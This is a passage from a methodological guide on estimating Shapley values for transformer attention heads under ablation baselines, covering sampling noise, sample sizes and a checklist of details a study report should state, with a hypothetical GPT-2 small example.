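For example, if the two correlations are 0.8 and 0.9, this limit is 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.83 between the baselines would then be little evidence that they disagree, but 0.5 would be strong evidence if the samples are large enough to estimate these correlations well.

Using the same prompts and orders for both baselines cancels much of the noise in the measured difference for one component. The errors are then no longer independent, so the formula doesn't apply. The researcher can instead resample the prompts and orders together and see how much the difference varies. *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly draws one random replacement value per head and keeps it fixed across the two conditions it compares. This removes noise, but the result still depends on the draw, so the comparison is worth repeating with several other draws.

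The number of samples needed also depends on the purpose. In *All for 1-Bit*, the quality of the compressed model stopped improving after about 60 sampled orders of the layers. That many was enough for allocating storage, but may not be enough to rank two similar layers reliably.

### What a report must state

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of transformer components and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. Saying only "Shapley values with mean ablation" therefore leaves out much of what another researcher would need. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for input features, which includes the output under study, the baseline, the sampling method and the random seeds. Studies of components need to report some further details. The table lists suggested items, with entries from a hypothetical study.

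| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and players | GPT-2 small, exact version; 144 attention heads; everything else stays on |
| Where the replacement goes | The head's 64 numbers before the output projection, at every position |
| Replacement value | One mean per head, over all positions of 1,000 stated IOI prompts |
| Working components | Recomputed on the altered residual stream, starting from the original prompt |
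| Inputs scored | 500 other IOI prompts, published with the code |
| Metric | Correct name's logit minus the other name's, averaged without normalization |
| Scores at the two extremes | Intact and fully ablated network, on the same prompts |
| Sampling | 2,000 random orders, no stopping rule, stated random seed |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each head from 100 resamples of prompts and orders |
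| Second baseline | Resample ablation, with one shared second prompt for all missing heads |

Some baselines need more detail. For resampling, the report should give the number of draws and say whether the metric was computed before or after averaging over them. For matched prompts, it should include all the pairs and describe what changes between them. For optimized constants, it should give the loss, the length of training, and whether the researcher optimized the constants separately for each coalition.

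Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. A Shapley study could report this average overlap for its ten highest-ranked components, along with the intervals for their values.

Publishing the sampled coalitions and the logits for each prompt also helps, because other researchers could then try a different metric or stopping rule without rerunning the model, although a new baseline would still require new runs.
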